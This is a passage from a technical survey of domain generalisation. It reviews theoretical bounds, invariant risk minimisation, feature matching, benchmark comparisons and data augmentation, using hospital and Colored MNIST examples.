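ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This gives group DRO a guarantee that reaches beyond mixtures, thanks to the random sampling. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, though for a slightly enlarged family of domains and a stricter error limit. With $G = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, keeping failures to 5% of domains takes about 260 sources by this formula. $G$ is at most of the order of the VC dimension times the logarithm of one over the margin, so a class that can learn within one domain can also learn across domains if it has enough of them. However,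 $G$ is generally hard to compute, as the paper acknowledges, so a hospital cannot use the theorem to work out how many partners it needs.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, study the average error over new domains instead of the share of failures. With $m$ examples from each of $k$ domains, they prove that the gap between pooled training and the best classifier in a typical class shrinks at the rate

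$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mk}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The first term comes from overfitting to particular patients and the second from overfitting to particular hospitals. If each of four hospitals increases its number of patients from 1,000 to 100,000, the first term falls from 0.016 to 0.0016, but the second stays at 0.5. (The formula leaves out constants, so only the proportions are meaningful.) A model for new hospitals should therefore be simpler, or more strongly regularised, than one for new patients at the old hospitals.

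They also prove that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case under covariate shift, even if all domains lie within a fixed distance of one another or cover the same inputs. They offer this as a reason why it has been hard for purpose-made methods to beat pooled training. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* reaches a similar conclusion for a repeated game in which an adversary keeps presenting new weightings of known subgroups. In that game, pooled training, sometimes with added noise, is minimax-optimal both within the mixtures and beyond them. These results rule out a large, general advantage for a method that relies only on the domains having come from a common source, but a method could still do better by exploiting a true fact about a particular family of domains.

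### A harsher bound and its experiment

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound for a learner that knows everything about each of its source domains. In their hard case, every domain sets the label of each input by tossing a biased coin, and the learner must find out which label is more common across domains. A hospital with a million patients still supplies only one toss per input. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best single classifier, a learner with VC dimension $d$ needs in the worst case about

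$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

source domains, up to a constant. That is around 1,000 for $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the coins are strongly biased, so that most domains agree, the requirement drops to the order of $d/\varepsilon$. Because the domains disagree about labels, this is a case of posterior drift.

Their experiments use two artificial datasets from DomainBed. In ColoredMNIST, the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the shape of the digit gives at most 75% accuracy. The images come in two colours, and the domains differ in how well colour predicts the label. Wang and colleagues drew the training domains at random and tested where colour doesn't help predict the label. Pooled training reached 67.0% accuracy with four domains, 71.4% with six, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. Group DRO was within 0.3 points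 of pooled training at each number of domains.

More domains clearly helped, but the test domain was in the middle of the training range. Colour agreed with the label in some training domains and disagreed in others, so the colour cue roughly cancelled out when there were enough domains. The second dataset has the same design, with training digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees and test digits by 45. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a toy problem with smoothly varying domains, where error fell below 10% with 20 training domains and below 5% with more than 50.

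Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, reply that the differences between domains matter as well as their number. They used the standard version of ColoredMNIST, which has two training domains. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but in 10% of the test images. Pooled training scored 28.3%. When they replaced the 80% domain with one in which colour agrees with the label in 50% of images, it scored 49.5%.

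That is a large gain, though it only brings the model up to chance accuracy. It also has a simpler explanation than the gap between the domains. The change lowered the average agreement between colour and label from 85% to 70%, below the 75% for shape, so relying on colour helped less in pooled training. The variance version of REx scored 28.0% and 49.4% in the same two tests, no better than pooled training. This is disappointing because REx assumes that the target is a larger shift in the same direction as the difference between the sources, and that is true here. However, the result may depend on the strength of the penalty.

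### Average, quantile and worst case

The guarantees above serve different goals, and the best model can depend on the goal. Suppose that nine in ten new clinics have 10%, 20% or 30% elderly patients, in equal numbers, and the remaining one in ten have 60%. Each of the three rules from the earlier example is then best by a different measure.

| Rule | Average error | Error that 90% of clinics stay within | Error at the worst clinics |
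|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| B | 12.8% | 14% | 20% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A company that serves hundreds of clinics should minimise the average error across them if every mistake is equally serious. This is the goal of both Blanchard papers and of Gouk and colleagues. A very low average also limits the number of domains with high error. If the average is 1%, at most one domain in twenty can have an error above 20%. A higher average gives much less protection. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 25% may mean perfect predictions in three quarters of domains and only wrong ones in the rest.

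They also give an example in which pooled training "fails". One classifier has an error of 30% in every domain, and another has no errors in half the domains and 50% in the other half. Pooled training picks the second, whose average error is 25%. That is the right choice by the standard Gouk and colleagues use, and it is wrong only for someone who needs the error to stay within 30% in every domain.

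Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a goal in between, because they consider average-case predictors fragile and worst-case predictors too cautious. The developer chooses a probability $q$, such as 90%, and minimises the error that a new domain will stay within with that probability:

$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{such that} \quad \Pr_{P \sim \mu}\big[R_P(f) \le t\big] \ge q$$

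Dwork and colleagues fix the error limit and bound the share of domains that exceed it, while Eastwood and colleagues fix the share and minimise the limit, which is a quantile of the errors across domains. An advantage of the quantile goal is that the developer must state how much risk is acceptable. But the errors on three source domains have no meaningful 90th percentile, so the method has to fit a smooth distribution to them, and the result depends heavily on the distribution's shape.

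### Sources that nobody drew at random

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) criticise most guarantees in the field for assuming either many diverse domains, sometimes infinitely many, or knowledge of the target. The assumption that domains are drawn at random is often just as doubtful.

The four styles in PACS are not a random sample from a population of image styles, and it is hard to say what that population would be, or whether it would include woodcuts or X-rays. Unless the population is defined, "most new domains" has no meaning. *NICO++: Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises PACS and similar datasets for having so few domains. Forty hand-picked styles would give a more varied test, but they still would not be a random sample.

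Hospitals do form a real population, but those in a dataset are usually the ones that had the staff and software to contribute. A guarantee from such a sample covers other hospitals of that kind. To cover remote clinics, the developer would have to draw the sources from a population that includes them. Hospitals may also be less independent than they look. If 60 hospitals belong to five chains, and a model always succeeds or fails in a whole chain together, the sample contains only five independent draws. The plausible share of failures for a model fixed in advance then rises from 5% to 45%.

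Change over time also breaks the assumption, because every source predates the target. Suppose the three hospitals in the example were one hospital in three successive decades, with its share of elderly patients rising from 10% to 30%. The share in the next decade would probably be 40%, which is outside the earlier range. Rule C would then have an error of 15% and rule B an error of 16%, so REx would help slightly if the trend continued. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, derives a bound for targets that differ from every source, but this bound, like the one in the previous section, includes a distance between source and target that no one can reduce without target data.

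Even a random sample of domains can miss a rare one where mistakes do serious harm. If 1% of clinics treat patients with an unusual condition, a sample of 60 clinics has a 55% chance of containing none of them, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires 299 clinics. A model that is wrong about every patient in these clinics adds at most one percentage point to the average error across clinics and may leave the 90% quantile unchanged. Group DRO does not help either if none of the sources is such a clinic. A developer who knows that these clinics exist would do better to recruit one on purpose. The sources would no longer be a random sample, but group DRO would then give that clinic's errors the same importance as any other source's, however rare such clinics are.

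## The assumption that a relation stays the same in every domain

A developer who cannot get data from enough domains, or from the right ones, can assume instead that some relation between features and label is the same in every domain. The source domains must then differ enough from one another to show which relations are stable, but they do not have to resemble the target. Researchers call this assumption invariance, a word they use for at least three different claims.

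### Three claims that share a name

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that a model computes from an input, such as the output of a neural network's last hidden layer.

- Matched features: the distribution of features, $P(\Phi(x))$, is the same in every domain. A method called CORAL penalises differences between the sources in the means and covariances of their features. Domain-adversarial training uses two networks. One tries to tell from the features which domain an input came from, and the other adjusts the features until it fails.
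- Stable prediction: the distribution of the label given the features, $P(y \mid \Phi(x))$, is the same in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, rests on a slightly weaker version, in which only the average label for given features has to be the same.
- Stable causes: the label arises from its direct causes in the same way in every domain, whatever else changes. This is the basis of invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2016.

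An example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, separates the three. In a medical version, exposure to a toxin causes an illness, and the illness raises the reading of a blood test. All three quantities are measured from their average:

$$\text{exposure} \sim N(0, s), \quad \text{severity} = \text{exposure} + N(0, s), \quad \text{test} = \text{severity} + N(0, 1)$$

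Here $N(0, s)$ is random variation with mean 0 and variance $s$, where $s$ is 10 at one hospital and 20 at another. The best linear predictions of severity are as follows.

| Predict severity from | Hospital 1 ($s = 10$) | Hospital 2 ($s = 20$) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 × exposure | 1 × exposure |
| Blood test | 0.95 × test | 0.98 × test |
| Both | 0.09 × exposure + 0.91 × test | 0.05 × exposure + 0.95 × test |

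Only the rule based on exposure is the same at both hospitals. Its mean squared error is 10 at one and 20 at the other, compared with less than 1 for the rule based on the blood test. It is more accurate than that rule at a clinic whose test kit gives readings ten times too high, because any rule that uses the test makes large errors there.

IRM keeps exposure as a feature because a given exposure goes with the same average severity at both hospitals. Feature matching would discard it because exposure varies more at hospital 2. Invariant causal prediction would also discard it, at least in its usual form, which requires prediction errors to have the same distribution everywhere. Exposure causes the illness, but the errors are larger at hospital 2. Arjovsky and colleagues designed the example to favour IRM, but it shows that a method can enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

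Invariant causal prediction is also impractical with many measured variables, because it searches through subsets of them, and 20 variables already have more than a million subsets. The search makes little sense for images, because no single pixel causes a label. Research on neural networks has therefore concentrated on matched features and stable prediction.

A stable feature can be an effect of the label rather than a cause, as when a disease produces the same symptom in every domain. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that their model of the problem works equally well in this case. But the probability of disease given the symptom stays the same across domains only if the disease's prevalence does.

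### From the IRM objective to a penalty

IRM looks for features on which one classifier $w$ is the best possible at every source at once. Among all such features, it chooses those with the lowest total error:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{v} R_i(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every source } i$$

Here $w \circ \Phi$ is the model that applies the classifier to the features. The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each source, and a learner would have to re-solve them all whenever the features changed. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version in three steps.

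1. They replace the constraint with a penalty. The learner may violate the constraint, but it pays in proportion to how far $w$ is from the best classifier at each source.
2. They measure this with a slope. The obvious measure is the distance between $w$ and each source's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. If the features contain the blood test shrunk to a thousandth of its size, each hospital's best classifier multiplies it by about a thousand to compensate. The distance therefore grows as the test fades from the features and falls to zero only when it disappears completely, so a learner that improves in small steps would never get there. The slope of the risk with respect to $w$ has no such jump, and for the usual convex losses it is zero exactly when $w$ is the best classifier.
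3. They fix the classifier. Shrinking the features and enlarging $w$ to match leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can make the penalty as small as one likes. To close this loophole, they set $w$ to the number 1 and let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself.

The result is the version that most people mean by IRM:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ R_i(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_i(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

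The output of $\Phi$ is a score whose magnitude indicates confidence. The derivative shows whether the loss at source $i$ would fall if all scores were scaled slightly up or down. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident at that source. The penalty is zero when slight rescaling would not lower the loss at any source. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is pooled training, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the penalty.

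This test checks a single number per source, which is much weaker than checking that the label depends on the features in the same way everywhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse. It also notes that a predictor can be invariant in whole populations and still fail the test on finite samples from them.

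### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST comes from the IRM paper. In its standard version, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour (red or green) agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the target domain.

When shape and colour predict different labels, colour predicts the correct one 75% of the time in the first source domain and 57% in the second. The best rule in each source domain is therefore to use colour and ignore shape. In the target domain, colour is correct in only about 4% of the cases where the two disagree.

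| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone, the ideal invariant model (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Pooled training fitted the source domains well, as it is designed to. Its accuracy there was even higher than the colour rule's, presumably because the network memorised some of the deliberately wrong labels. Zheng and Teng's higher figure for pooled training, given in the previous section, comes from the same design with a different training set-up. IRM recovered most of the accuracy lost in the target domain but fell about eight points short of the ideal.

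Suppose a model predicts from colour with 85% confidence, which matches its average accuracy across the two sources. Its confidence is too low in the source where colour is right 90% of the time and too high in the one where it is right 80% of the time, so the derivative in the penalty is nonzero in both. Shape is right 75% of the time in both sources, so a model that predicts from it with 75% confidence has the right confidence in each, and both derivatives are zero.

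Matching the overall distribution of features would not remove colour, because colour already has the same distribution in both sources and the target, with about half the images red. Matching the features within each class would help, because the share of red images within a class differs between the sources. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that such class-conditional matching could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, but add that it would fail if the mix of digits differed between domains.

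Invariance across the training domains may not hold in the target domain. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) split the error of domain generalisation methods into components and found that most of the methods fail on Colored MNIST because they achieve invariance only on the training domains. On Camelyon-17, the tumour dataset from WILDS, making the features invariant made them less useful in unseen domains.

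### Matched features and unequal label rates

Suppose 50% of patients are ill at one hospital and 10% at another, and a method has matched the features perfectly. Any classifier that uses these features calls the same share $r$ of patients ill at both hospitals, because it receives the same distribution of features at both. At the first hospital its error is at least the gap between $r$ and 50%, and at the second it is at least the gap between $r$ and 10%. So

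$$R_1(f) + R_2(f) \;\ge\; |0.5 - r| + |r - 0.1| \;\ge\; 0.4$$

If 50% of patients are ill at the first hospital and 10% at the second, a classifier that labels 30% of patients ill at each hospital misclassifies at least 20% of patients at both. A classifier that labels 10% ill at each may be perfect at the second hospital but misclassifies at least 40% of patients at the first. This holds even if some blood marker identifies every ill patient. Such a marker is high in more patients at the first hospital than at the second, so perfect matching has to remove it.

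The limit of 0.4 follows from a theorem about demographic groups, rather than hospitals, in Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). Earlier that year, *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), made a similar argument for domains. Its bound uses a different measure of distance and is weaker, giving about 0.07 for these rates. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms which match features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ.

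In domain adaptation, one of the two hospitals is the target, and the damage may occur only there, without raising training error. In domain generalisation, both hospitals are sources, so the damage appears as higher training error. A developer can reduce it by weakening the matching penalty or by matching within each class, which allows the share of patients called ill to differ between hospitals. With either change, the developer still cannot tell whether the features will match in the target.

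Matching can also fail when label rates are equal. In a second example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both domains perfectly. If the features are the source inputs plus 1 and the target inputs minus 1, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly, but every value has opposite labels in the two domains. Any classifier that uses these features therefore has source and target error rates that add up to 100%.

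Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training between three collections of digit images with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This pattern fits the theory, but the decline could have other causes.

### How many sources IRM needs

IRM does not require equal distributions of features, so the label-rate argument does not apply to it. Its main weakness is that a mixture of spurious features can look stable when there are few sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse this in a model where each input combines genuine features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with spurious ones, whose relation varies by domain.

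In the following invented example, half the patients in each hospital are ill. The table gives the average value of each feature among the ill, and the average among the healthy is the same number with the opposite sign. Every feature has independent noise with variance 1.

| Hospital | Genuine marker | Image brightness | Image contrast | Brightness + contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
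| Source 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Target | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Brightness alone predicts illness better at source 1, and contrast alone does so at source 2, so the IRM constraint rules out using either alone. Their sum predicts illness equally well at both sources, so the best classifier that uses the marker and the sum is the same at both and satisfies the constraint. IRM selects this classifier because it is 99% accurate at the sources, compared with 84% for the marker alone. In the target, its accuracy is 42%, while the marker alone would still be 84% accurate. Pooled training of a linear model would find the same rule as IRM.

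A third source would help. If ill patients there had an average brightness of 1 and an average contrast of −1, the sum would average 0 and would no longer match the other two hospitals. No other mixture of brightness and contrast would have the same average at all three hospitals either, so only the marker would remain.

This is the general pattern. When the inputs are a linear mixture of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor is the solution of IRM if and only if

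$$k > d_s$$

where $k$ is the number of sources and $d_s$ is the number of spurious dimensions (brightness and contrast make two). The theorem assumes unlimited data from each source and rules out certain coincidences between sources. Each source adds one equation that a spurious mixture has to satisfy. As long as there are no more equations than spurious dimensions, some mixture satisfies all of them. It can even happen that a model with no genuine features at all has a lower error in the sources than the best invariant predictor.

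Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved a guarantee for the linear case. It requires even more sources, but they called it pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST fits the weaker condition because it has two sources and one obvious spurious dimension, colour, although it does not follow the linear model exactly. But photographs from two hospitals could differ in hundreds of ways that happen to correlate with the diagnosis.

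For non-linear features, more sources may not help in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the genuine features when an input's spurious features are close to those typical of any source. For all other inputs it uses every feature, as a model trained on the pooled sources would. Almost all the source data are close enough for the model to use only the genuine features, so it looks invariant and its IRM penalty is tiny. Distinguishing it from a truly invariant model would take a number of examples exponential in $d_s$. If the target's spurious features are far enough from those of every source, the model uses them for nearly all target inputs. If the spurious relation is also strongly reversed in the target, the model gets nearly every input wrong.

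The theorem shows that such a model exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that training a network would find it. Even so, it means that a small penalty does not guarantee good predictions far from the sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to related methods, including the variance version of REx. The guarantee does hold if the sources roughly cover the space of possible domains, but the researchers would then expect pooled training or group DRO to do just as well.

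### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Vuong and colleagues give a more general account of why these methods disappoint. Their goal is a model that is optimal in every domain, seen or unseen. They assume that the sources between them contain every value of the causal features, and that an input determines how likely its label is, whichever domain it comes from. Two conditions are then necessary:

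- The model is optimal in every source.
- Its features keep all the information in the input about the invariant features. They may contain other information too.

Meeting both necessary conditions does not guarantee generalisation. A model that is optimal in every source domain is certain to generalise if its features are strictly invariant, if the sources cover every combination of causal and spurious features, or if it also remains optimal under every transformation that leaves the causal features unchanged. No one can check any of these further conditions with only a few sources. Methods that push towards them therefore have no guarantee of meeting them, and Vuong and colleagues argue that such methods often violate one of the necessary conditions in the process.

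Feature matching is their main example. When label rates differ, it raises the error in the sources, as at the two hospitals above. Another example is the information bottleneck, which removes as much information from the features as it can without hurting source accuracy. On PACS, strengthening the bottleneck penalty a hundredfold cut average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. With sketches as the target, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%, perhaps because the model had discarded the shape information that sketches depend on. IRM violates neither condition in their analysis, but they say it offers no significant advantage over pooled training when there are few sources.

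Whether the conditions are necessary depends on the goal. In Colored MNIST, the ideal invariant model is 75% accurate in both source domains, while predicting from colour is 90% accurate in one and 80% in the other, so the invariant model fails the first condition. No model can be optimal in all three domains, because colour carries information about the label that shape does not, and the relation between colour and label reverses in the target. Vuong and colleagues' account covers problems in which the causal features contain all the information the input has about the label. Colored MNIST is instead a case of posterior drift, where a developer has to give up accuracy in the sources to protect it in other domains.

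### Comparisons with equal tuning

Many papers on invariance methods reported gains over pooled training, but they used different networks, data splits and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove these differences. They ran nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented pooled training matched the state of the art on all seven.

Later results on the five photographic and style datasets in DomainBed are similar. In the comparison by Vuong and colleagues, pooled training averages 63.3% accuracy, domain-adversarial training 62.6%, the variance version of REx 61.9% and IRM 61.6%. Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scores 33.9% against 40.9% for pooled training. Their own method averages 64.6%. It matches features only among inputs for which the model predicts similar label probabilities, which reduces the harm from unequal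 label rates. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and is not designed to produce invariance, scores higher, at 66.9%. Adding IRM to SWAD lowers the average to 65.4%.

Two large comparisons from 2026 extend the testing beyond photographs. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced MMDG-Bench, which tests models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks, giving every method the same data splits and the same number of tuning trials. They compared pooled training with eight specialised methods, one of which, JAT, uses domain-adversarial training. The benchmark does not include IRM or CORAL. Its oracle is a model trained on target-domain data.

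| Task | Pooled training | JAT (adversarial) | Best of the eight | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 63.0% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 69.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults under four operating conditions | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment across datasets | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

(The figures for actions use video, sound and optical flow, which records movement between frames.)

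Dong and colleagues call the gains over pooled training marginal. That is fair for the sentiment task, but it understates the gains on the kitchen task, where the best method gained between 4 and 6 points with every combination of inputs, and on motor faults, where the best method gained 8. However, the best method differs between tasks, and choosing it after seeing the test results overstates the advantage of specialised methods. MBCD had the highest average on the kitchen task with video and sound, but it came last on motor faults, below pooled training.

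The large gain on motor faults is also weak evidence for invariance, because it came from MOOSA, which trains the network on extra tasks such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. JAT, which uses adversarial matching, gained only one point there. Still, JAT's average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.1 points higher than that of pooled training in all ten combinations of dataset and input that Dong and colleagues tested with several sources. Adversarial matching seems to have helped a little here, unlike on the DomainBed datasets. All the methods remain far below the oracle, by more than 20 points on motor faults.

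Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran 410,400 experiments on recognising activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. The target was either a new dataset or a new position of the phone on the body. They compared pooled training with twelve other training objectives on four types of network. None of the twelve was significantly better than pooled training overall, and several were significantly worse when the target was a new dataset.

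Across all the settings tested, CORAL beat pooled training in 40.6% of runs, and its accuracy was 1.2 points lower on average. The variance version of REx beat pooled training in 33.6% of runs and was 4.6 points lower. These figures include badly tuned runs, so they mostly reflect the risk of using the methods without being able to tune them well. IRM was not tested.

Napoli and Borin got larger gains by combining components. For new phone positions, the best combination was an improved recipe for pooled training, a round of pretraining without labels, and a network that adjusts its filters to each input. It raised accuracy from 47.6% to 52.5%. Replacing the improved recipe with the REx penalty gave the second-best result, 51.8%. A penalty that does harm by itself may still be useful when combined with other components.

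### Whether the comparisons are fair to invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated the defence that the usual datasets don't contain the problem IRM addresses. In most image datasets, people label pictures by what they see. If they do this the same way in every domain, the relation of label to input is already stable, and pooled training has a good chance of success. Invariance should matter more when the label does not come from the input, as when a developer trains a model on X-rays to predict biopsy results. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet do not test for posterior drift (see the first section), so a poor result for IRM on them is weak evidence about the biopsy case.

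The 2026 comparisons weaken this defence without refuting it. An activity produces the motion signal and a fault produces a motor's vibration, so in both cases the label causes the input. CORAL and the variance version of REx still brought no overall benefit in activity recognition. But moving a phone from the waist to the shin changes nearly the whole signal, so there may be no stable relation left for these methods to find.

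Pooled training may also do well because it can approach an invariant model by itself. Arjovsky and colleagues note that if some model makes no errors in any domain, minimising the pooled error over many sources moves towards it. Varied sources can help even when no perfect model exists. In Colored MNIST, if colour agrees with the label less often than shape does on average across the sources, the most accurate rule for the pooled data is to go by shape, so pooled training would need no invariance penalty.

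Meeting this condition is not enough for real networks. Zheng and Teng's more varied pair of sources, described in the previous section, met it, but training on the pooled sources still did no better than chance, probably because colour is easier for a network to learn than shape. Wang and colleagues came within one percentage point of the ideal 75%, but they used 192 randomly drawn sources.

IRM should therefore have the greatest advantage over pooled training when there are few sources and a spurious feature correlates with the label in the same direction in all of them, as in the original Colored MNIST. But with few sources, the condition $k > d_s$ allows only a few spurious dimensions. A developer with scans from three hospitals would have to assume that the hospitals differ in at most two spurious dimensions, and could not confirm this from the scans alone.

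## The assumption that the ways domains differ are known

Sometimes a developer has no data from the target but knows what will be different there. The camera will be tilted, say, or it will be night. The developer can then imitate the change on source data, or build a model that ignores it, and one source domain may be enough. This approach rests on three premises:

- Known family: the developer can write down, simulate or learn a family of transformations that includes the change from source to target.
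- Intact labels: no transformation in the family changes the correct label.
- Reach: the transformations used in training go as far as the target does.

Each premise can fail, as an example with handwritten digits shows. Suppose the training images are upright black digits on white paper, and the developer rotates each one by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
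| Digits tilted by 20 degrees | All three premises hold |
| Digits tilted by 70 degrees | Reach fails, because no training image was turned so far |
| White digits on black paper | Known family fails, because no rotation swaps black and white |

Allowing rotations of up to 180 degrees would cover the 70-degree tilt, but a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9. Suppose 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the digits, and half of all training images get a half turn. An image that looks like a 6 or a 9 is then equally likely to have either label. Any classifier will mislabel half of these images, which gives an error rate of 10% even if it gets every other digit right. No classifier can avoid these errors if the target camera is upside down half the time, but if the camera is always upright, the developer has needlessly removed the only cue that separates a 6 from a 9.

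### Augmentation

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the source examples, with their labels unchanged. In place of the average loss on $n$ examples, the learner minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i)\big]$$

where $g$ is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a crop, a rotation or a change of colour. It presupposes very little, because most developers take their transformations from a standard list. They hope that a mixture of ordinary distortions will also prepare the model for distortions that are not on the list.

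Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested this hope on the networks of the time in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They took nine basic transformations, trained a network on small photographs with each of the 512 possible subsets, and tested it on 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They also used the features of a separate network to measure the distance between the augmented images and each corruption. Error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The resemblance can be easy to miss. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur, so this transformation helped against motion blur even though no training image contained any.

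They then built ten new corruptions for ImageNet that were unlike those in the standard benchmark but no harder for an ordinary network.

| Training | Error on standard corruptions | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of transformations) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
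| AugMix (overlaid common transformations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary augmentation shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1 on the new corruptions. The broader schemes in the last two rows kept more than half of their advantage. Five models whose robustness came from something other than augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions were probably not just harder for every model.

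Adding more kinds of distortion to the training data also does fairly little harm to accuracy on each kind. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of noisy and blurred images, the error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy. A developer who is unsure which distortion to expect can therefore include many kinds, as long as none of them makes the labels wrong.

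### New styles and generated images

Style augmentation presupposes that domains differ in appearance while the content of the images carries the label. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review several versions. A common one works inside the network, on feature maps, which are the grids of numbers that a layer computes from an image. If a map has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, each value $z$ in it becomes

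$$\sigma' \cdot \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

where $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ come from another training image or from a blend of two. The pattern within the map stays the same, but its overall level and contrast change. If there is only one source domain, its images may have little variety of style to borrow, so one variant multiplies the statistics by random factors instead. Another method splits an image into its Fourier amplitudes, which mostly carry style, and its phases, which mostly carry structure, and changes only the amplitudes. (Text prompts can steer features too, as a later section explains.) All of these methods can damage labels that depend on appearance, for example when colour shows whether a fruit is ripe.

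An image generator can make larger changes. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*, Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues (2023) used the pretrained generator Stable Diffusion to redraw each source image in the style of every source domain, with prompts such as "a cat in painting style". They added the results to the original images and used pooled training, choosing settings with source data only.

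| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 85.5% | 66.5% | 40.9% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 68.7% | 41.5% |
| Images redrawn in source styles | 88.5% | 68.2% | 43.1% |
| Images also redrawn in the target style | 89.5% | 70.8% | 44.8% |

Redrawing images in source styles gained about two to three points over pooled training, though CORAL did slightly better on OfficeHome. The last row uses a description of the target, which makes it zero-shot domain adaptation. The DomainNet figures for redrawn images come from a single run with default settings, because the method had produced more than 4 million images and a full search would have taken too much compute.

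Why the method works is less clear. Hemati and colleagues argue that the new images fill the gaps between domains. On PACS, however, varying each image within its own domain gave 87.5% accuracy, and crossing between domains added only about one point. Hemati and colleagues also found near-duplicates of held-out target images among the generated ones. The generator was presumably trained on many sketches and cartoons, in which case part of the gain comes from that pretraining rather than from knowledge of how the domains differ.

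### Randomised simulators

The assumption that labels stay correct when a scene's appearance changes is easy to satisfy in a simulator, because the developer places every object and so knows the right answer however strange the lighting or texture. Domain randomisation uses this freedom to vary simulated scenes so widely that, according to *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

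They trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, for use by a robot arm. For each of the simulated training images they randomised:

- the positions of the objects and the number and shape of irrelevant ones, from none to ten
- the textures of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, each a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern
- the number, position and character of the lights
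- the position, angle and field of view of the camera
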